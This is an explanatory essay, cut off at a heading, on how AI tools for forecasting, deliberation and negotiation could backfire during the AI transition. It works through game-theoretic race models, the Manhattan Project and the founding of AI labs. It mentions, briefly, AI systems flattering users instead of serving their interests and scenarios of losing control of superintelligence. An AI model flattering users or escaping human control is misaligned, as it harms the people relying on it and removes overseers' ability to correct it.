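# Ways improved collective reasoning could backfire during the AI transition

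## What improving collective reasoning means, and why its effect is disputed

Collective reasoning, or collective epistemics, is how a society or group gathers evidence, forms beliefs and uses those beliefs to make decisions. It covers what a cabinet learns before a vote, what a company's researchers conclude about their own product, and what newspaper readers think about both. In the past few years, a small group of researchers, funders and software builders has argued that people should soon start using AI to improve collective reasoning. They want it to be better in time for the AI transition, the period in which AI comes to do most of the work that now needs human thought. Others, including some who share their fears about AI, suspect that better collective reasoning could make the transition go worse.

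Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, has described the programme in the most detail. Its *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposed that perhaps 30% of the people working on risks to humanity's survival should already focus on speeding up helpful AI applications, and gave high priority to tools for knowing and tools for coordinating. The careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours is more cautious. Its *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* supports having a few hundred more people work in the area, but warns that some of their work could do harm.

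The usual case for the tools starts from the pace of change. 80,000 Hours expects that AI could compress a century of progress into a decade, leaving months for decisions that once took years, and institutions handled early COVID-19 warnings badly even at the old pace. The case also assumes that hardly anyone with power wants a catastrophe. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), by Lukas Finnveden, attributes most of the risk to "unforced errors", which people should make less often if they see their situation clearly. Having the tools even slightly earlier might matter. 80,000 Hours gives the example of tools for checking compliance with safety agreements, which would be far more useful a few months before dangerous systems exist than a few months after.

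By late 2026 the hurry looks less hypothetical. Very large companies are competing to build more capable general-purpose models, and AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, can already negotiate and complete sales. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that specialised AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, with models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. AI also keeps progressing faster than forecast. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem, one of a short list of famous questions in mathematics, within the year, and by November it had solved one. Control has not kept up with this progress. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes getting an AI system to serve its user's real interests, instead of flattering the user, as an unsolved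 problem.

### The proposed tools

Forecasting is the most mature of the proposals. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) proposes a service that would take a question in everyday words, make it precise enough to score, and return a probability. Much of the technology for this already exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a system from the company Cassi AI that led the institute's public leaderboard in July 2026. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent material, discards what is stale or irrelevant, and has several models forecast. Another model then reviews their reasoning and produces a final forecast.

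ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters, the psychologist Philip Tetlock's name for people with an unusually good record of prediction. Harford (2026) explains in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who calls everything 50-50 scores 50. The scores are all much closer to 50 than to 100: the typical superforecaster scores 68.9, the best specialised AI 68.8, ordinary people 62.8 on average, and a language model with no special tuning a little over 61.

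One weakness of this comparison is that the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024, while the bots are answering different ones now. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and as Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a perfect record on whether the sun will rise proves nothing. A contest on the forecasting site Metaculus avoids this problem by giving people and bots the same questions. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was about 20 points.

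In scenario planning, people work out what might happen and what would drive events one way or another. The developer of *Deep Future*, an AI agent for this work, describes a reader who sees a news story about rare-earth minerals and in 15 minutes gets an analysis of supply chains, possible futures and early warning signs that would take a human team days. The Future of Life Foundation supported the research. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, by Agachi, Pasternak Jørgensen and Hickman for RAND and Metaculus, proposes combining scenario planning with forecasts from a crowd.

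Automated open-source intelligence (OSINT) would cheaply analyse public sources such as company filings, past statements and news reports, as investigative journalists and intelligence analysts do now. It is still mostly a proposal. In one of Forethought's examples, a company blames a hack on a foreign state while its competitors blame an insider. The tool lays out the evidence for each explanation, gives the first a 23% probability and the second 77%, and lets readers enter their own starting assumptions.

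*I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a working fact-checking bot that drafts corrections to election rumours for Community Notes, the system on the social network X that lets users attach context to misleading posts. The bot cannot publish a note by itself, because notes appear only after enough raters with differing perspectives agree that they are fair and accurate.

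Assisted deliberation means using AI to help a group find out what its members can accept. In Forethought's version, a system interviews each participant privately, maps where they agree and disagree, drafts a statement, and redrafts it as people object. Forethought cites the Habermas Machine, built in 2024, as an early example that participants found valuable.

In negotiation, the AI goes further and bargains on someone's behalf. For a week in 2026, the AI company Anthropic ran a small classified-ads market for its San Francisco staff in which its model Claude acted for both buyers and sellers. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal* gives the totals as 186 deals, more than 500 listed items, and just over $4,000. Anthropic's *Project Deal* also tested whether stronger models would have an advantage over weaker ones. The stakes were far lower than in an arms treaty,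 and Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes bargaining does not exist yet.

### Three different complaints

Some sceptics doubt that the tools will work. That doubt is now much weaker for ordinary forecasting, but it still applies where the AI transition needs help most. Someone choosing a policy wants a conditional forecast, which predicts what will happen if the policy is adopted. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions about a year earlier, they did significantly worse than on plain ones, and the experts Alexander spoke to still rated them below top superforecasters. Even a good conditional forecast may not reveal a cause. For example, a bad economy can bring the opposition to power and then persist, so an accurate forecast would link that party with a bad economy it didn't cause. Scenario tools have a more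 basic problem, since nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until that year.

Another complaint is that the tools will not matter, however well they work. Abramovitch (2026), a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, argues this in *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*. By Abramovitch's count, donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct money to where it does the most good, have put nearly $100 million into forecasting and cannot point to demonstrably better decisions. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute replied that the research had informed some very important decisions, many of them confidential, and that forecasts about AI already shape careers and company strategy. The claim about AI forecasts is easier to believe, because anyone can see people acting on them. But a commenter in the same discussion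 pointed out that evidence of this influence does not show that the influence is good.

Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether an action's overall effect is good or bad. Suppose a donor thinks a new forecasting service will do somewhere between 1 and 100 units of good. The donor is very unsure how much good it will do, but has no doubt that it will do some. If the range instead runs from 40 units of harm to 60 of good, the donor doesn't know whether the service will help or hurt, and might be right to refuse it even if it were free. A tool that fails needs more work and one that makes no difference wastes money, but neither problem is a reason to stop someone else from building the tool, as the risk of harm might be.

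In *What I want from long-termists*, Ball (2022) suggests that campaigners who slow down American AI developers to make time for safety work might let a less restrained project in China take the lead. Ball doubts that AI threatens humanity at all, and thinks people who try to improve the distant future seldom admit how often their efforts risk backfiring in this way.

*What's the clearest example of a complex cluelessness sign flip*, a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks for cases in which a new consideration moved a narrow range of estimates from one side of zero to a narrow range on the other. One candidate was the early effort to warn people about the dangers of advanced AI, which supposedly once looked robustly good. The questioner disagreed, guessing that most of the people involved had never been confident about whether it would do good or harm. If that guess is right, this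 uncertainty has been present since the warnings began.

Proponents of the new tools mostly accept that the tools could do harm as well as good. Forethought's best guess is that tools for forecasting and analysis will do good overall, but it calls this "a judgement call that's worth revisiting". It expects some ways of advancing coordination tools to be beneficial on balance and others harmful. Elsewhere it writes that AI's effect on how people make sense of the world "could go either way".

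Here, a backfire is an improvement in reasoning that makes outcomes worse than they would have been without it. A fact-checking tool that misleads some readers has not backfired if it helps many more, and a disaster that follows a good forecast is not a backfire if it would have happened anyway. If people trust a tool that reasons badly, that counts as a backfire only if the tool replaced something better or came as part of a wider improvement. Progress on the two weaker complaints makes backfire a more pressing concern, because a forecast that nobody believes or uses can hardly start a race.

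### Capacity, information and agreement

"Better epistemics" covers at least three things, though both sides often talk about it as if it were one quantity. Reasoning capacity is a group's general ability to work out answers, including answers to questions nobody has asked yet. Information means particular true facts, such as how well a new model writes code or how far behind a rival laboratory is. Agreement is how widely people share a view, right or wrong.

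People can get better information, or come to agree, without reasoning any better. Harford observes that much of the value of forecasting comes from doing it. For example, Tetlock and two colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Someone who asks an AI system for a probability gets the information without that practice, and may be no better at thinking about the next question. Similarly, a leaked test result can change every laboratory's plans without making anyone there wiser, and people who all consult the same chatbot can agree completely and still be wrong.

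Capacity, information and agreement also go wrong in different ways. Capacity helps its owner pursue any goal, and the owner need not be human. 80,000 Hours worries that building excellent forecasting systems could improve AI's own ability to plan. Information can cause harm through how other people react to it. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* considers a country that believes, rightly or wrongly, that it is losing an AI race. The country might see defeat as a threat to its existence and respond in extreme ways. An accurate report that it was losing could provoke this response just as easily as a false one. Agreement does harm by removing the people who would have caught a mistake. Forethought describes how people might trust an early, flawed tool so much that better ones could not replace it.

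One goal that comes up constantly in this debate is shared situational awareness, which means that the main actors have an accurate picture of AI's progress, value and dangers, and know that the others have it too. If two governments each understand that a certain kind of AI is dangerous but suspect that the other does not, their awareness is not shared. They lack common knowledge, which is something everyone knows, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on. Some forecasters aim to create it. One who worked on the 2025 and 2026 AI forecasting surveys explained, in a comment on Abramovitch's essay, that the surveys are meant to establish common knowledge of how fast AI is moving relative to expectations and to show whose predictions hold up, rather than to be used directly in decisions. But an accurate picture includes AI's value as well as its dangers, and an actor may respond more strongly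 to the value.

### Four routes to harm

The arguments that better collective reasoning could backfire follow four main routes:

- Accurate news about what AI is worth, or about who is ahead, can push companies and states into a race, in which each gains by moving faster and cuts safety to do so.
- Tests, forecasts and reasoning tools that help people understand AI can also help developers build it sooner, or draw more money towards it.
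- People who rely on the same models, sources or experts can settle together on a confident mistake and find it very hard to reverse.
- Those who already have the most money and computing power may get the best tools, and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

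## Why more knowledge cannot hurt one careful decision-maker but can hurt a group

One theorem seems to show that better reasoning cannot backfire. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that a rational person who can look at relevant evidence before making a decision, without giving anything up, never expects to do worse by looking. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson asked why people prefer probabilities that take more facts into account, and her answer was that they can expect to gain more by acting on them.

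### One lab with a free test

Suppose an AI lab is deciding whether to release a new system. Release is worth +10 to the lab if the system is safe and −100 if it is unsafe, and holding it back is worth 0. The lab thinks there is a 20% chance that the system is unsafe, so the expected payoff from release is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, and the lab holds the system back. If the lab gets a free test that is always right, it will release the system only if it passes, which has an 80% chance of happening. The lab's expected payoff then rises from 0 to 0.8 × 10 = 8.

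A less reliable test is worth less, but its value never falls below zero. If the test is right 90% of the time, the lab will still release a system that passes, and the lab's expected payoff is 5.2. If the test is right only 70% of the time, a pass leaves too much doubt, so the lab holds the system back whatever the result, and the test is worth 0.

Good's proof works the same way for any decision. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one action for every possible case. Someone who looks first can pick the best action for each result, and can still pick the same action every time if that is best. In symbols:

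Σₖ P(Eₖ) × maxⱼ U(Aⱼ given Eₖ) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ P(Eₖ) × U(Aⱼ given Eₖ)

Here the Eₖ are the possible results, the Aⱼ are the available actions, and U is the expected payoff of an action once the result is known. The left side is the payoff from looking first, and the right side is the payoff from choosing without looking. They are equal only if one action is best whatever the result. Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation in *Don't Look Now*. If the US government wants to maximise total income, giving each state the tax system that suits it best will do at least as well as imposing one system on all of them.

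Good's theorem is about expected payoffs, so a free test can still turn out badly. The test that is right 90% of the time creates a 2% chance that the lab will release an unsafe system, which it would never have done without the test. The lab accepts that risk because it expects to gain more from releasing safe systems. But suppose the harm to the public from an unsafe release were 1,000 rather than 100, while a safe release was still worth 10. The public would then expect to lose 12.8 from a test that the lab values at 5.2. The theorem applies only to the decision-maker's expected payoff, measured by the decision-maker's own values.

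It also rests on several assumptions, which Ahmed and Salow set out. Looking at the evidence must cost no money, take no time and use up no other opportunities. The person must maximise expected payoff and update beliefs by conditionalisation, which means adopting the probabilities that their old beliefs already implied if this evidence turned up. Looking must also not affect anything that the success of the choice depends on.

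Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for one person. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point in any of 60 directions, and can tell its position only to within one step. If the hand is at 53, the person learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three are even, so it now seems worth paying 60 cents for a bet that pays $1 if the position is even, but the bet loses because 53 is odd. If the position is even, the person makes a losing bet on odd in the same way, so they would do better not to look. The example works only if people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is, and philosophers disagree about whether that is possible. For most practical decisions by a single person, Good's advice looks safe.

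### When other people react

The lab's test had no effect on whether the system was safe, but other people may change what they do when they find out what someone knows.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives an example in which two firms with the same costs each decide how much of a good to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If one firm sees the other's output before deciding, it has more information but earns less than if both had decided at the same time, even though nothing else about the market is different. The firm that moves first knows that its rival is watching, so it produces a lot, and the rival's best response is to cut back. Suppose the price is 12 minus total output and production costs nothing. Firms that decide at the same time produce 4 units each and earn 16 each. If one moves first, it produces 6 units and earns 18, while the better-informed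 follower produces 3 and earns 9.

The leader's reaction to being watched hurts the follower. A follower who peeked in secret would see the leader producing 4 units, also produce 4, and still earn 16. Neyman (1991) generalized this point in *The positive value of information*, arguing that the usual examples compare two different games and showing that, in a proper comparison, a player who is the only one to learn more can't be worse off.

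Information can also hurt everyone who receives it. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel, 2021) describes a card game devised by Bassan and colleagues. One player guesses aloud whether a hidden card is red or black, and then the other player guesses. If only one is right, that player gets $6 and the other gets nothing. If they make the same guess, they get $2 each. When neither knows the colour, the second player does best by guessing the opposite of the first, so one player always wins $6 and each gets $3 on average. When both know the colour, they both name it and get $2 each.

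The total prize shrinks from $6 to $4. This couldn't happen in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel prove that in a broad class of zero-sum games, more information never hurts the player who gets it. An AI race with a shared risk of disaster isn't zero-sum, so their result doesn't rule out that more information could hurt the participant who gets it.

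The best-known case of information that hurts everyone comes from Hirshleifer's *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971). Hirshleifer imagined people who own claims to corn in different possible futures. Someone who would have plenty of corn in one future and little in another can trade claims on the first for claims on the second. But if an outsider announces which future is coming before anyone has traded, claims on the other future become worthless and it is too late to spread the risk. Hirshleifer concluded that a community of risk-averse people would pay the outsider to keep quiet.

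Later economists usually explain the Hirshleifer effect in terms of insurance. *Risk sharing with private and public information* (Denderski and Stoltenberg, 2017) describes the conventional view that better information about people's future incomes removes the chance to insure them. Suppose two farmers know that hail will destroy one of their crops, but don't know which. Each crop is worth 100. If they agree in advance to share what survives, each is sure of 50. If a perfect forecast identifies the unlucky farm before they agree, the lucky farmer has no reason to share, so one gets 100 and the other gets nothing. The average is still 50, but before the forecast arrives, each farmer has an even chance of getting nothing. Health insurance has the same problem. *A closer look at insurance markets*, from strategy+business, points out that an insurer who knew about a customer's family history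 of chronic disease could refuse to cover them.

The harm depends on timing and on whether people can do anything useful with the news. A forecast that arrives after the farmers have signed a binding agreement does no harm. If it arrives early enough for them to protect the crop, that benefit must be weighed against the lost insurance. Hirshleifer accepted that public information can be valuable when it improves production. *The Two Faces of Information* models both effects together and finds conditions in which public information is undesirable on balance, even when it is free and precise.

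Hirshleifer also showed that people can be eager for information that is useless to the group. In one example, everyone will have 200 units of corn in a good future and 80 in a bad one. A trader who alone learns that the good future is coming can trade claims on corn in the bad future for claims on corn in the good one, and end up with 333 units. If everyone learns it, prices adjust at once and everyone still has 200 units.

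### Two labs and one prize

An invented game between two AI labs shows how the same kind of news can help or hurt. Each lab chooses to be careful or to go fast. Winning is worth V. If both labs make the same choice, they are equally likely to win, but if only one goes fast, it wins for certain. Each lab that goes fast also does expected damage of d to both labs, for example by raising the risk of a serious accident. Lab A's payoffs are as follows, and Lab B's are the mirror image.

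| | Lab B is careful | Lab B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | V/2 | −d |
| **Lab A goes fast** | V − d | V/2 − 2d |

Each lab gains V/2 − d by going fast, whatever the other does, so both go fast whenever they expect V to be more than 2d. But each ignores the damage it does to the other, so they end up in a prisoner's dilemma, where each gets 2d less than if both had been careful.

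Now suppose the labs start out unsure about V or d, but both could learn the answer from a forecast or a test before they choose.

| What the labs are unsure about | Payoff to each if they stay ignorant | Average payoff to each if both learn |
|---|---|---|
| V is 2 or 8 (d = 3) | 2.5 (both careful) | −0.5 |
| V is 4 or 10 (d = 3) | −2.5 (both fast) | 0.5 |
| d is 1 or 4 (V = 6) | −2 (both fast) | 2 |
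| d is 1 or 6 (V = 6) | 3 (both careful) | 2 |

The two values in each row are equally likely. In the top row, the labs expect V to be 5, which is less than 2d = 6, so both are careful and get 2.5. If they learn that V is 2, they stay careful and get 1 each. If they learn that it is 8, they race and get 4 − 6 = −2 each. Learning V therefore lowers each lab's average payoff from 2.5 to −0.5. In the next row, the labs expect V to be 7, so without the news they race and get −2.5 each. If they learn that V is 4, they are careful and get 2 each. If they learn that it is 10, they still race and get −1 each. Here, learning V raises each lab's average payoff from −2.5 to 0.5.

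Learning the level of danger can also help or hurt the labs. If d is 1 or 4, labs that don't know which expect 2.5 and race. Learning that the danger is high makes them stop racing, and the average payoff rises from −2 to 2. If d is 1 or 6, labs that don't know which expect 3.5 and are careful. Learning that the danger is low makes them race, and the average payoff falls from 3 to 2.

Whether the news helps depends on what the labs would have done without it. If they would have been careful, news can only start a race, but if they would have raced anyway, it can only stop them. A critic and a supporter of better forecasting could therefore agree about how labs respond to every piece of news and still disagree about whether forecasting helps, because they disagree about how labs behave now.

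News about danger has one advantage over news about value in this game. Starting or stopping a race changes each lab's payoff by 2d. When the news is about V, d is the same whatever the labs learn. When the news is about d, the labs start racing only if d turns out to be below V/2 and stop only if it is above. Any race the news prevents would therefore have done more damage than any race it starts. This gives some reason to prefer research on the dangers of AI to research on its value, although the bottom row shows that research on the dangers is not guaranteed to help.

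The labs would find it hard to protect themselves by agreeing not to learn V. In the top row, if only Lab A learns V, it is careful when V is 2 and goes fast when V is 8, so it gets 1 or 5, an average of 3. Lab B still expects V to be 5, stays careful, and gets 1 or −3, an average of −1. Lab A has gained 0.5, as Good's theorem predicts when a rival's behaviour is fixed. But Lab B can then raise its own average from −1 to −0.5 by learning V too. The decision whether to learn V is therefore itself a prisoner's dilemma, because each lab does better by learning V whatever the other does, but when both learn it, each lab's average falls from 2.5 to −0.5.

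People sometimes choose information that leaves them worse off. In *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, Jamison and Karlan (2008) ran an auction experiment in which pairs of bidders made sealed offers for an imaginary piece of art, and the higher bidder kept the difference between the bid and the art's value to that bidder. Some pairs knew each other's valuations and others didn't. Bidders made an average profit of 8.04 per round without this information and 5.91 with it. But 72 of the 105 players in the results had said beforehand that they preferred to have it. Players who disliked unknown odds were more likely to want the information, which may partly explain this preference.

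In an ordinary auction, though, the seller gains from the higher bids, so information that hurts the bidders needn't hurt society. Similarly, customers may benefit when AI labs compete harder. The two-lab game leaves out customers, as well as everyone else an accident could harm.

### When common knowledge helps

In a prisoner's dilemma, the players can understand their situation perfectly and still race. If V is 8 and d is 3, and both labs know it, telling each that the other knows it too changes nothing. In a stag hunt, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if sure of the other's help, and a hare otherwise.

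Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race between states to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They think such a race could provoke war, produce a system nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to overthrow the winning state's democracy. A state that understood this would prefer not to race if it believed its rivals would hold back.

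Suppose a careful lab loses a further 5 when its rival goes fast, because a reckless winner now has power over it. This turns the two-lab game into a stag hunt. If V is 6 and d is 4, two careful labs get 3 each and two fast labs get −5 each. A lab that goes fast alone gets 2, and the careful lab it beats gets −9. Each lab now wants to do whatever the other does, and both do better if both are careful. But being careful is risky, and it is the better choice only for a lab that is more than 80% sure its rival will be careful too.

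Now suppose that both labs have privately learned that d is 4, but each thinks there is a 25% chance that the other still believes it is 1. A lab that believed d was 1 would go fast whatever its rival did. Neither lab can therefore be more than 75% sure that the other will be careful, so both go fast and get −5, even though both know how dangerous it is. Publishing the evidence, so that each lab knows the other has seen it, removes this fear, and both can then be careful and get 3. This is the best case for shared situational awareness, but it requires common knowledge and not just better private information for each lab.

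Common knowledge makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If two labs each expect the other to go fast, both will still go fast. Similarly, *Positive value of information in games* proves that when one outcome is best for every player, more information leaves them with a stable way to reach it that is at least as good for everyone as any stable outcome under less information, but it doesn't prove that they will take it. Public evidence also has to be accurate, because people may rely too heavily on a signal they know others have seen, as the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin have modelled.

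*The Manhattan Trap* argues that checks on compliance could be far from perfect, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. Its illustrative payoffs are 10 each for restraint, 1 each for a race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone, so a state need only be about 11% sure that its rival will hold back. In the two-lab version, a lab needs to be 80% sure, even though restraint is also much better than racing there, because a lab loses much more by being careful alone than it gains by matching its rival's restraint. Katzke and Futerman's case for imperfect checks therefore depends on the assumption that being left behind isn't much worse than racing.

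They give another example in which that assumption fails. A government thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that a rival will build superintelligence first, which it considers just as bad. The government would therefore build it, and would hold back only if convinced that the rival's chance was below 10%.

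The same contest can be a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, depending on how bad the players think a disaster would be. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can either pause or race, where a racing winner has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI. If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and extra speed usually decides who wins, the paper's formulas imply that both states race when they think the harm from losing control would be less than about 1.6 times the value of winning. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a stag hunt. Above that, each pauses whatever the other does. When one state is well ahead, it can also happen that the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

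In the same model, making the winner harder to predict makes a pause easier to sustain. Doubling the term for this unpredictability lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues interpret the term as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and conclude that certainty encourages racing. But in their equations, the term controls how reliably the faster side wins, so the result is better evidence about unpredictable contests than about doubt over whether superintelligence is possible. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's earlier race model covers another kind of knowledge, how far ahead or behind a rival is.

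Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states consider losing control equally bad, and leave differing beliefs for later work. Within those limits, if evidence convinced both states in the model that a disaster would be worse than either had thought, their prisoner's dilemma could become a stag hunt, where trust can keep both sides from racing. Evidence that a disaster would be milder could turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

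## How learning what AI is worth can start or speed up a race

In the two-lab game, learning that the prize was large immediately made two careful labs race. In practice, specialists first have to make the discovery, then somebody has to convince someone who controls a budget, and a rival has to notice the spending and decide to match it. The news can fail to start a race at any of these steps.

### From a finding to a race

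The full chain has five links:

- Evidence appears that a technology would be decisive. Nothing more happens if it stays in a drawer, or if the specialists who could explain it don't believe it.
- A leader comes to believe in a large prize. The leader may still wait if the prize looks decades away, or if coming second would be almost as good as winning.
- The leader gives the work money and political priority. Other needs may come first, or the leader may decide that the technology is too dangerous to build.
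- A rival notices. Secrecy can prevent this, and so can inattention.
- The rival speeds up. It may instead be too poor to compete, prefer to copy the winner later, or offer a deal.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) lists the beliefs that lead people to want a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. Supporters believe that someone could build AGI soon, and that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They also believe that their country's safety depends on who gets that advantage, and that somebody else is racing for it or soon will be.

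Forecasts and tests can show that AGI is close, but they show much less about how a winner would behave or what a rival intends. Even a perfect forecast of AI's abilities therefore starts a race only when combined with other beliefs, which may be false. A large prize is not enough to start a race either. Countries compete to grow richer, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that there is no GDP race, because no level of wealth ends the competition.

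The belief about the rival can also be self-fulfilling. If two governments each speed up only because they think the other is racing, both will soon be racing.

### The atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, went through every step in this chain. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written largely by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. Einstein and Szilard thought such a bomb might be too heavy for an aircraft, so they pictured it arriving in a port by boat. Roosevelt set up a committee, and its first research grant was $6,000.

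The committee lacked a believable figure for the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. In 1939 the French physicist Francis Perrin had estimated tens of tonnes for ordinary uranium. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated a critical mass of about 600 grams for pure uranium-235, the rare form that splits most easily. They proposed a bomb of about 1 kg.

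Frisch and Peierls's figure was much too low, since a bare sphere of uranium-235 needs roughly 50 kg. They had overestimated how readily fast neutrons split it. But they were right on the main point, that a bomb needed kilograms of material rather than tonnes, so an aircraft could carry it.

In July 1941 the British government's MAUD committee raised the estimate to about 11 kg and thought the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. This news almost failed to reach anyone who could use it, because Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, had locked the British reports in his safe. When the physicist Mark Oliphant flew to the United States that August, he found that the American committee's other members hadn't seen them.

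The American project moved quickly once the evidence was out of the safe. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, took the British conclusions to Roosevelt in October. In November a committee of the National Academy of Sciences estimated the critical mass at between 2 and 100 kg. Roosevelt approved full-scale production plants in June 1942, and the army took over that summer. The project eventually cost about $2 billion and employed about 125,000 people at its peak.

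The estimates of 2 to 100 kg were precise enough for the decision, despite their wide range, because they only had to rule out a need for tonnes of uranium. A bomber could carry even 100 kg, and a large enough factory could produce it.

The estimates did not force anyone to race, however. In February 1942 a German army report gave a range of 10 to 100 kg, close to the American one. The German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. After a briefing from the physicist Werner Heisenberg that June, the armaments minister Albert Speer paid for a modest programme. Within a few months, two governments with nearly the same estimate had made opposite choices. The United States had more industry to spare and expected a longer war. American scientists also feared they were behind, while the Germans thought they were ahead.

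The American fear was well founded at first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered in 1938 that uranium atoms split, and the German army had started its own project in 1939. Frisch and Peierls argued that if Germany might get the bomb, the only effective defence was to threaten it with the same weapon. But from the middle of 1942, the United States was racing against a competitor that had stopped trying to build a bomb. Allied investigators found convincing proof of this among captured papers in Strasbourg in November 1944. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project when he learned that Germany had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the United States dropped the bombs on Japan in August 1945.

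The Soviet Union noticed the project partly because of the effort to hide it. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that British and American scientists had stopped publishing on the splitting of uranium, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin. Spies supplied the details. Even so, the Soviet programme that began in 1943 was small. Stalin made it a top priority only after Hiroshima, which had more effect on him than years of secret reports about the bomb's value. The first Soviet test followed in August 1949.

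Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing if he had known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. In 1954 he told the chemist Linus Pauling that signing the letter was the one great mistake of his life, though the German danger had given some justification for it. He probably overrated his part, since the letter led to a committee and $6,000, and the MAUD calculations did far more to persuade Roosevelt two years later. His regret also concerned Germany's progress rather than the physics. Better reasoning about uranium sped up the bomb. Better intelligence about Germany would have removed the reason many scientists gave for building it, though it might not have stopped the project, since the news from Strasbourg didn't.

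The atomic bomb is strong evidence that learning a technology's value can start a race. No company wanted to buy atomic bombs, so nearly all the speed came from what governments believed. AI differs because it earns money at every stage. Its dangers also differ. Wartime leaders valued the bomb for its destructive power, and the one danger that would also have harmed the winner was that an explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. Physicists discussed this in 1942, calculated that it was practically impossible, and carried on. Many of the dangers people fear from AI would harm the winner too, and no calculation has ruled them out.

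### Laboratories that began as a response to danger

Some of the people most worried about AI founded the companies that now compete to build it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010. Legg told an interviewer in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered disease. Hassabis and Legg met one of their first investors, Peter Thiel, through a conference of the Singularity Institute, a group that existed largely to warn about dangerous AI.

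Google bought DeepMind in 2014, which helped bring about OpenAI. In a May 2015 email that later came out in a lawsuit, Sam Altman told Elon Musk that people almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. They launched OpenAI that December with several researchers. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful rival came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that rival and start helping it. Some of its staff then left and founded Anthropic in 2021, again out of concern about safety.

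In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), explains that he thought the danger depended on how people built AI, so a careful company could reduce that danger for everyone by publishing safety methods and setting an example that others would copy. For instance, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices made them choose it. He reports that rivals become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it.

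Amodei also admits that the strategy works better for a company in the lead, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. Mowshowitz thinks the safety improvements don't justify the racing, because even Anthropic's standards are far too low, and adds that a company could set a good example from second place.

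These three companies would probably not exist in anything like their present form without their founders' beliefs about how much AI would matter, but those beliefs didn't create the whole industry. Google already had a team working on large neural networks in 2011, and its researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working on translation. The graphics chips that made the new methods practical were originally developed for video games. Worry about AI probably brought the present competition forward by some years and brought more safety researchers into it, but revenue from search engines and advertising would eventually have paid for much of the same work.

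The founders had learned that AI was dangerous as well as valuable, and they responded by building it. This fits the earlier example from *The Manhattan Trap*, in which a government builds superintelligence despite the risk because it fears a rival's version more. Someone who believes that AI is dangerous and that others will build it anyway can easily conclude that they should build it first. Anthropic now applies the same argument to countries. It wants democracies to lead in AI so that authoritarian governments don't set the rules.

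### AlphaGo and two forecasts

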